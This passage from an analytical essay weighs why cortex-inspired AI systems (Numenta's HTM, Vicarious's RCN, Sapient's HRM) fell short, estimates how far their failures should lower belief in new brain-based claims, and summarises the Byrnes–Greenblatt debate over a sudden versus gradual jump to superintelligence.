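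HTM also had the attention of influential people in AI. According to The Register, Demis Hassabis mentioned it in a 2010 talk as one of the viable approaches to general AI, alongside Hinton's networks. He co-founded DeepMind that year, and the company went on to build its systems with deep learning.

### Which explanations the record can separate

The systems had different weaknesses, which helps narrow down some of the six explanations. Missing goals can't explain poor forecasting or poor recognition of photographs. Hand-built structure explains the limits of RCN and Monty well, but not those of the second HTM, which had little of it. Weak outside criticism explains the delays better than the outcome. The limits of local learning fit the second HTM best, and the experiments with other learning rules independently support this explanation.

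Numenta ran something close to a test of this last explanation. Starting in 2019, it built sparsity, one of the central ideas of the second HTM, into deep networks that learned by backpropagation, and the result was a useful product. This suggests that sparse activity was not the problem, although the rest of the network had changed as well.

We can't tell from the record whether the learning rule was weak or the theory was wrong, because the rule was part of the theory. If the cortex does assign credit across many layers by some local means, then Hawkins's account left out the most important step. Similarly, RCN had hand-built structure instead of features trained towards a final goal, so its failure on photographs is consistent with both the bitter lesson and the lack of such training. Nobody will pay to enlarge a system that can't improve with size, so the lack of scale may be a result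 of the other failures rather than a separate cause.

An experiment could do better by changing one thing at a time. Al Mubasher and Awad say what would overturn their view that local rules don't scale: a strictly local rule would have to equal backpropagation on the full ImageNet test, or in a language model of the GPT type, with comparable training compute. They knew of no such result. For Numenta's ideas, a fuller test would train four networks on the same text or video:

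| Network | Structure | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Several layers of the second HTM, with a learned encoder | Numenta's local rule, extended to the encoder |
| B | The same as A | Backpropagation, with smooth stand-ins for on-or-off cells |
| C | The same as B at first, but training can loosen the structure | Backpropagation |
| D | A standard deep network | Backpropagation |

Each would need to run at several sizes, over perhaps a thousandfold range of computation, because a single size can't reveal a trend. The possible results would point to different causes:

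- If B keeps up with D while A falls behind, the learning rule was at fault.
- If A and B both fall behind but C catches up as it grows, the built-in structure was the handicap.
- If A starts badly and closes the gap with size, the system only needed scale.
- If A predicts as well as D but can't plan, and a further stage of training with rewards fixes this, the missing part was reward.

Even a clear result would not show whether the cortex works as Hawkins thinks. Only recordings from brains can settle that. But the experiment would be inexpensive. Judging by nanochat's training cost, network D could reach GPT-2's level for under $100. Even if the HTM versions needed a hundred times as much computation because they suit the chips so badly, each would cost less than $10,000 to train at that size.

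## What the record implies for new claims about the cortex

The experiment with four networks would take few resources, but hardly anyone will run something like it before judging the next announcement. Most people will go by the track record. Others have said they understood how the cortex learns, and their machines did not become generally capable. How far should this lower belief in the next claim?

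### From three failures to a probability

Count a claim as a success if machines built on its principle become generally capable. The first HTM, the second HTM and RCN then make three attempts and no successes. Monty is still in development, so it doesn't count yet. A rule devised by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance that the next attempt will succeed, after s successes in n attempts:

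P(next success) = (s + 1) / (n + 2) = (0 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 1/5

One in five is probably too high. The rule starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which implies a one in two chance before anyone has tried. That is very generous to anyone who claims to have worked out the cortex. A sceptic might start at 1 in 20 and replace the 2 in the formula with 20, which gives 1/23 after three failures. The failures lower the generous estimate from 50% to 20%, but the sceptical one only from 5% to about 4%.

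The three attempts were also far from independent. Hawkins and George founded Numenta together, both companies began with the idea of a common cortical algorithm, and RCN kept the first HTM's probabilistic approach. Statisticians allow for this by replacing n with a smaller effective number, where r is the correlation between the attempts:

effective n = n / (1 + (n − 1) · r)

If r is 0.5, the three attempts count as 1.5 and the estimate rises to 29%. If r is 1, they count as one and the estimate rises to 33%. Shared founders should make the next claim more credible, because repeated failures by one group are weaker evidence about everybody else.

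The record should count for more against Hawkins's next system than against a stranger's, because his would share ideas with the attempts that failed. To illustrate with invented starting figures, suppose there was an even chance that those ideas were sound, and that each attempt had a one-in-three chance of working if they were. The first attempt then had a 17% chance of success. After three failures, the chance that the ideas are sound drops to 23%, and the chance that the next attempt works drops to 8%.

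### Other promises based on the brain

Three other well-known projects belong in the count, though they did not all promise the same thing.

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, said in 2009 that a simulation of the human brain was possible within ten years. In 2013 the European Union made his plan the centre of the Human Brain Project, with a planned budget of about a billion euros. The project ended in 2023 without such a simulation.

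In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), the inventor Ray Kurzweil described the neocortex as a hierarchy of about 300 million pattern recognisers and proposed building machines the same way. He joined Google that year to work on language. The language models that later succeeded at Google and elsewhere were transformers trained by backpropagation.

Spaun, which Chris Eliasmith's group at the University of Waterloo published in 2012, simulated 2.5 million neurons and used a simulated arm to do eight tasks, such as copying digits and completing number patterns. It did not become a generally capable system, but Eliasmith's group presented it mainly as a model of the brain, so calling it a failed promise is a little harsh.

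Neural networks are a difficult case for anyone who judges new claims by past failures. In 1958 *The New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network, to walk, talk, see, write and be conscious of its existence. It did none of this, and the networks of the 1980s disappointed people again. Somebody who applied Laplace's rule to those two failures in 2004 would have given the next attempt a one in four chance of success, but that attempt, deep learning, succeeded.

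| Cases counted | Successes | Attempts | Chance for the next claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| First HTM, second HTM and RCN | 0 | 3 | 20% |
| The same three, treated as one | 0 | 1 | 33% |
| The three, plus Markram, Kurzweil and Spaun | 0 | 6 | 12.5% |
| Those six, plus neural networks as one success | 1 | 7 | 22% |
| Those seven, plus 20 forgotten failures | 1 | 27 | 7% |

The last row is there because nobody keeps a list of failed brain-inspired programs, and there must be many. The figure in the row above it is also generous because it counts neural networks. They took the idea of a simple neuron from biology, but their learning method did not come from the cortex, and nobody had to understand the cortex to make them work. Leaving them out for that reason gives a lower figure.

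The answer therefore ranges from about 4% to 33%, depending on choices that the data can't settle. Most of that range is low enough to justify doubt about a new claim, but even 4% is too high to justify ignoring it.

### Why Byrnes expects a sudden jump

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that somebody will eventually find the fairly simple learning algorithm he thinks the cortex runs. He argues that this will lead abruptly to superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field.

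Byrnes takes the human brain as proof that such an algorithm exists. The brain's design has to fit into a fairly small genome, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with that same design went on to invent farming, science and rockets. Byrnes thinks language models lack this "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that enormous amounts of computing power and engineering make up for it.

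Byrnes criticizes existing theories of the cortex as harshly as any critic of Numenta does. He says there are dozens of them, they give conflicting accounts of what each layer does, and their simulations are "unimpressive toy models". He argues that a correct and complete theory would give a program that could do everything the cortex does. He takes the failures as evidence that the discovery is still to come.

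His estimates are far from what most AI researchers expect:

- Training a system of human-level ability from scratch might take one gaming graphics card, and about a thousandth of the computation that language models used in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so this would mean about 2 × 10²².
- Going from the first impressive result to superintelligence might take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about language models, assumes millions.
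- In calendar time, the same step would take two years at most, and might happen within a single training run.
- The new method will probably arrive 5 to 25 years after 2025.

The second estimate matters most, and Byrnes defends it by comparing how the systems learn. A language model begins by imitating human text, so it becomes useful early. He expects a brain-like system to be more like AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned board games by playing against itself. Such a system has to learn from scratch, so most of the research goes into reaching human level. After that, it can improve further with more training, more simulated neurons and higher speed. Researchers could also draw on some 100,000 neuroscience papers whose details would then make sense.

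Byrnes expects the new method to look like a minor research field until shortly before the jump, with a few benchmark wins, a few commercial uses and little interest from most people. He points out that deep learning was itself a minor field as recently as 2012.

A hard idea can go undiscovered for a long time even when the reward for finding it is large, which is one answer to the objection that somebody would have found such a valuable algorithm by now. Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but he points out that suitcases went without wheels for a long time. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that nobody had proved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize.

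### Why others expect visible steps

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two researchers on AI risk, debated how gradual the transition to powerful AI would be (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). In Christiano's picture of a gradual transition, the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Yudkowsky thought a small group could produce the decisive system with little warning.

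Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues against Byrnes in a comment under *Foom & Doom 1* that progress will be gradual. Before anyone has the complete method, they will have a weaker and less efficient version, and they can get useful results by running it on a large cluster or combining it with language models. Greenblatt expects such a system to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He adds that an algorithm can be simple to describe but slow to develop. The core of a modern language model could be described in thirty pages, but it took years to develop.

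He also questions the comparison with game-playing programs. From the training record of AlphaGo Zero, a forerunner of AlphaZero, he estimates that ten times as much computation improved play by two to four standard deviations of human ability. Going from a skilled player to one far beyond any human would then take 30 to 300 times as much computation. He expects progress to be slower for AI in general, about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase around the level of top human experts. If that rate held for the whole climb of 5.5 standard deviations, the increase would be:

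10^(5.5 / 1.2) ≈ 38,000 times

A climb that long would leave other people time to notice.

Another commenter argues from evolution, which keeps a change only if it helps straight away. If the cortex's algorithm evolved through, say, 20 innovations, each should be useful before the rest are in place, and researchers who rediscover a few of them should see results. One reply is that engineers developed the steam engine in useful steps, but somebody copying a finished one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece goes in. Byrnes answers that a half-finished system may well work, but will do nothing that language models can't already do better, so nobody will pay attention.

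A third objection is that much of the discovery may already have happened. Several designs that differ from the transformer perform about as well, but not clearly better. This suggests that they share a limit and that most of the gains come from scale. If the cortex has the same limit, there may be no large jump left to find. The objection is speculative, since every design compared is a deep network and the limit could be specific to deep learning.

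Byrnes returned to the dispute in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, arguing that developers of a given kind of system soon get close to the best efficiency it allows. If so, a new kind of system would not need a long series of improvements. He calls his case study of language models fairly weak evidence. Kaplan's account of recent algorithmic progress fits Greenblatt's view better.

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) approaches the timing without any theory of the brain. It uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted T years will probably last about as long again. The chance that it ends within the next t years is:

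P = t / (t + T)

The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of an equally important new method within three years is 3 / (3 + 9), or 25%. For something as important as deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% in a little over five years. The essay doesn't expect a new method to cause a sudden jump in progress, because AI companies have little reason to risk switching to one while the old one keeps improving. When the old one stops improving, they will try the alternatives they already know about, and progress will continue.

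These figures cover new methods of any origin, so the chance of one that comes from studying the cortex must be lower. The essay also points out that developers used the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT mostly to build bigger systems, and that the data centres now exist. That helps Byrnes's case a little, because developers could scale up a working method very quickly.

### How Numenta and Vicarious bear on the dispute

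None of the cortical systems made an abrupt jump between 2005 and 2026. This is only weak evidence against Byrnes's view, because he expects nothing dramatic until somebody has the right algorithm, and he doesn't think Hawkins or George had it. He describes a promising method just before its breakthrough as having a few benchmarks, a few customers and some enthusiasts, which fits Numenta in 2015 almost perfectly. The description also fits hundreds of methods that never had a breakthrough, so an observer can't tell from a method's obscurity whether it will have one.

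The gradual view gets a little more support. Deep learning, the one approach in this history that became general, showed visible progress long before it did. Convolutional networks were recognizing handwritten digits in 1989 and classifying photographs in 2012, and general language models came years later. The 2012 ImageNet result was a sharp jump in one score, but it was still far from general capability.

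However, the cortical systems gave visible partial results too. The first HTM beat a convolutional network when both had few training images, and RCN read CAPTCHAs after seeing a handful of clean letters. Partial results alone are therefore a poor signal. Deep learning's results grew as researchers added data and computing power and moved on to new tasks, while those of HTM and RCN changed little.

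Numenta's history also bears on the argument from evolution. Over 20 years its researchers proposed sparse codes, neurons that predict, and reference frames, the sort of separate innovations that should each be useful and add up. Each helped with some narrow task, but they did not add up, since Monty uses neither the sparse codes nor the predicting neurons. Either these were not the cortex's innovations, or the cortex's parts only work well together, which would favour Byrnes. The long list of other things that went wrong makes the first explanation more likely.

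### False alarms and missed warnings

Suppose somebody announces a cortical algorithm, experts take it seriously, and it turns out to be nothing. They have lost some weeks of work and perhaps a little credibility. If the claim was real and they ignored it, the loss could be far larger, because a generally capable system that few people were expecting would leave little time to make it safe. Checking a claim makes sense whenever

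p · L > C

where p is the chance that the claim is real, L is the cost of missing it and C is the cost of the check. With a chance of only 1 in 1,000 and a check that costs $100,000, the check is worthwhile if missing a real discovery would cost more than $100 million. That is a low bar.

The same calculation is a reason to avoid dramatic reactions. Stopping other safety research to prepare for one company's algorithm, or asking governments to act on a press release, has far greater downsides than checking the claim, so p must be much higher to justify it. People also stop listening after repeated alarms. Somebody who had treated the 2013 CAPTCHA video as a sign of imminent general AI would have struggled to get attention for the next warning.

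The harm from missing a real warning depends on whether progress is gradual or comes in a sudden jump. If it is gradual, an observer who dismisses a real method this year can change their mind next year when it produces better results. If Byrnes is right and it comes in a jump, there may not be time for that. He also thinks tens of thousands of groups could train such a system, which would make it very hard to regulate after the discovery. He concludes that researchers should work now on making brain-like AI safe, while it still looks irrelevant. That advice doesn't depend on whether any particular claim is true, so a run of false claims is not a good reason to reject it.

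### Five tests for a new claim

The failures at Numenta and Vicarious suggest some questions that would have exposed the trouble earlier:

1. Does the system do well on a test that somebody else designed, with answers its makers haven't seen? Numenta wrote the anomaly benchmark that its own detector won.
2. What happens when an outsider removes the supposedly cortical part and keeps everything else? The second HTM's taxi forecasts got better.
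3. Does it keep improving with more data and computing power, at a cost that stays reasonable? The first HTM stored nearly 30 new patterns for every digit it trained on.
4. Can the same system, or at least the same training procedure, handle unrelated tasks? RCN was good at outlines and had nothing to offer on a sentence.
5. Have its makers forecast a definite result by a definite date? Phoenix's remark that Vicarious did not expect full AI before 2028 at least named a year. Hawkins's forecast of human-like machines in less than 20 years depends on other researchers adopting his ideas.

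Removing the cortical part is the most useful of these for judging a theory of the brain, because a system can score well for reasons unrelated to the theory. Whether a system improves with scale matters most for judging danger.

A method can fail several of the tests and still turn out to be right. Neural networks in 1990 had no convincing record of improving with scale. But they would have passed some of the tests, because the same procedure could already train networks to read digits and to pronounce English text. The tests are better for judging whether a claim is true now than for ruling out an approach permanently.

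### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025 Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore, published the *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), or HRM. HRM was a very small network, with 27 million weights, modeled partly on how the brain processes information in a hierarchy and at several speeds. The paper reports that it learned to solve difficult Sudoku puzzles, mazes and ARC puzzles from only about 1,000 examples. Guan Wang, who founded the company with William Chen, said in a company press release that "it will reach, then surpass, human intelligence". According to Fortune (2025), he and Chen believe the design can surpass transformers entirely.

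ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. HRM handles one like this:

1. It receives the new grid, x, and a label that identifies the puzzle.
2. A fast module updates its internal state a few times: z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x).
3. A slow module then updates its own state, using what the fast one produced: z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L). The two repeat this cycle.
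4. The network produces an answer and a score for whether to stop. If it doesn't stop, it goes through the whole process again from where it left off. This is the outer loop, which runs up to 16 times.

Both of HRM's modules are transformers, and the network learns by gradient descent. The claim for HRM is therefore about how to arrange a deep network, and even complete success would be poor evidence that anyone had found the cortex's learning rule.

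The release drew more than 4 million views on the social network X. A thread on the Thousand Brains Project's forum, *How Does the Hierarchical Reasoning Model Fit into the TBP?*, quoted a post reporting that HRM outperformed the much larger models Claude 3.5 and o3-mini on puzzles including ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the test.

ARC Prize, which runs the test, then checked the result. In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025), it reported that HRM scored 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, compared with the 41% Sapient had reported on public ones. ARC Prize called this impressive for such a small model and found no sign that HRM had merely fitted the public puzzles. HRM scored 2% on ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize did not consider meaningful progress. The two runs cost about $350 in computing.

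ARC Prize next changed parts of the system to find out which ones mattered.

| Change | Effect on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles |
|---|---|
| Replace the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | At most about 5 percentage points lower |
| Go through the outer loop twice instead of once | 13 points higher |
| Go through it eight times instead of once | Score doubles |
| Train only on examples from the puzzles in the test, without 560 other puzzles | Falls from 41% to 31% |
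| Use 300 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Almost no change |

Replacing HRM's hierarchy, the part that was supposed to come from the brain, with a transformer made little difference. The comparison favoured HRM, because nobody had tuned the transformer and HRM used more computation. Most of the benefit came from the outer loop, mainly from using it during training. A network trained with the loop scored more than 15 points higher than one trained without it, even when it had only one pass to answer.

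The figure of 1,000 examples also leaves out altered copies. For the ARC test, HRM trained on 960 puzzles, with up to 1,000 rotated, flipped or recoloured copies of each, or as many as 960,000 versions. Making such copies is easy and legitimate, as it was when Yousef and colleagues did it with CAPTCHAs, but other networks can benefit from it too.

HRM did worst on transfer. To answer a puzzle, it gets only the new grid and the puzzle's label, not the worked examples. It learns during training which rule belongs to which label, so it can't attempt a puzzle whose label it hasn't trained on. This isn't cheating, because the answers to the new grids stay hidden during training, but it is very different from looking at three examples and working out the rule, as a person does.

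When ARC Prize raised this criticism, the HRM team replied that replacing the labels with worked examples was a complex engineering problem. They said that in earlier versions, worked examples had done well on larger sets of similar puzzles, but labels had done much better on the small ARC set. ARC Prize did not repeat those experiments. The reply is a plausible defence of the labels as a practical choice, but it doesn't address the finding that an ordinary transformer could replace the hierarchy.

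Later work agrees with that finding. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) replaced the two modules with a single small network that runs repeatedly. According to the *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025), this simpler system can match or exceed more complex hierarchical ones. It has the same weakness with labels. Its score falls to zero when it receives a blank or random label, according to *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025). *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) compares several designs over 16 steps of work on a puzzle. HRM and other transformers that run in a loop steadily corrected their mistakes, but a plain transformer did not improve.

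Looped transformers existed before HRM, and researchers didn't need the theory about fast and slow regions to build them. Sapient could still fairly say that the brain also runs in loops. ARC Prize (2025) called 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop", so HRM did help draw attention to a useful method.

The effect on belief in the claim can be worked out roughly. Start with the 12.5% from the six earlier failures, which is odds of 1 to 7. Suppose a true claim about the cortex would fail the removal test 10% of the time and a false one 80% of the time. Failing then divides the odds by 8:

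1/7 × 0.1/0.8 = 1/56

That is a probability of about 2%. Under the same assumptions, a pass by HRM would have multiplied the odds by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, and raised the probability to 39%. The percentages for the test are guesses, but one good experiment changes the probability more than most of the earlier arguments about which failures to count.

### HRM-Text, the 2026 claim

On 18 May 2026 Sapient Intelligence (2026) announced HRM-Text, a language model with a billion weights, built on the same design. The company described the model's reasoning and general performance as competitive, after training on as little as a thousandth of the text that leading models use. This claim is more interesting than the one about puzzles, because HRM-Text is about 37 times as large as the first HRM and neither version of HTM nor RCN was ever applied to language. The design has therefore passed part of the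 transfer test, although Sapient had to train a new model for the new task.

Like Vicarious's figure of 50,000, the thousandfold saving depends on the choice of comparison. Leading models train on so much text partly because they are much larger and are meant to cover nearly every subject. A fair comparison would be with an ordinary transformer that has a billion weights and similar scores. The choice of text matters too. Sapient Intelligence trained its model on "structured public datasets", according to its *HRM-Text-1B* page, and carefully chosen text can greatly reduce the training needed whatever the design, as it did when nanochat matched GPT-2.

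A saving in text is also not an equal saving in computation, because a network that runs in a loop processes each word several times. If HRM-Text did 16 times as much work per word as an ordinary model of its size, a thousandfold saving in text would be about a 60-fold saving in computation. That would still be remarkable if it held up against a good baseline.

Sapient has released the model openly, so outsiders don't have to wait four years for the method, as they did with Vicarious. A straightforward removal test would compare three models of the same size, trained on the same text with the same total computation: HRM-Text, a looped transformer without the hierarchy, and a plain transformer. Repeating the test at several sizes would show whether any advantage grows or shrinks with scale. If HRM-Text beat both of the others by a margin that widened with size, its hierarchy would deserve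 much more attention than it did after the 2025 results. If the looped transformer did equally well, the hierarchy would again be unnecessary. Wang's forecast about surpassing human intelligence is harder to test, because he attached no date to it.
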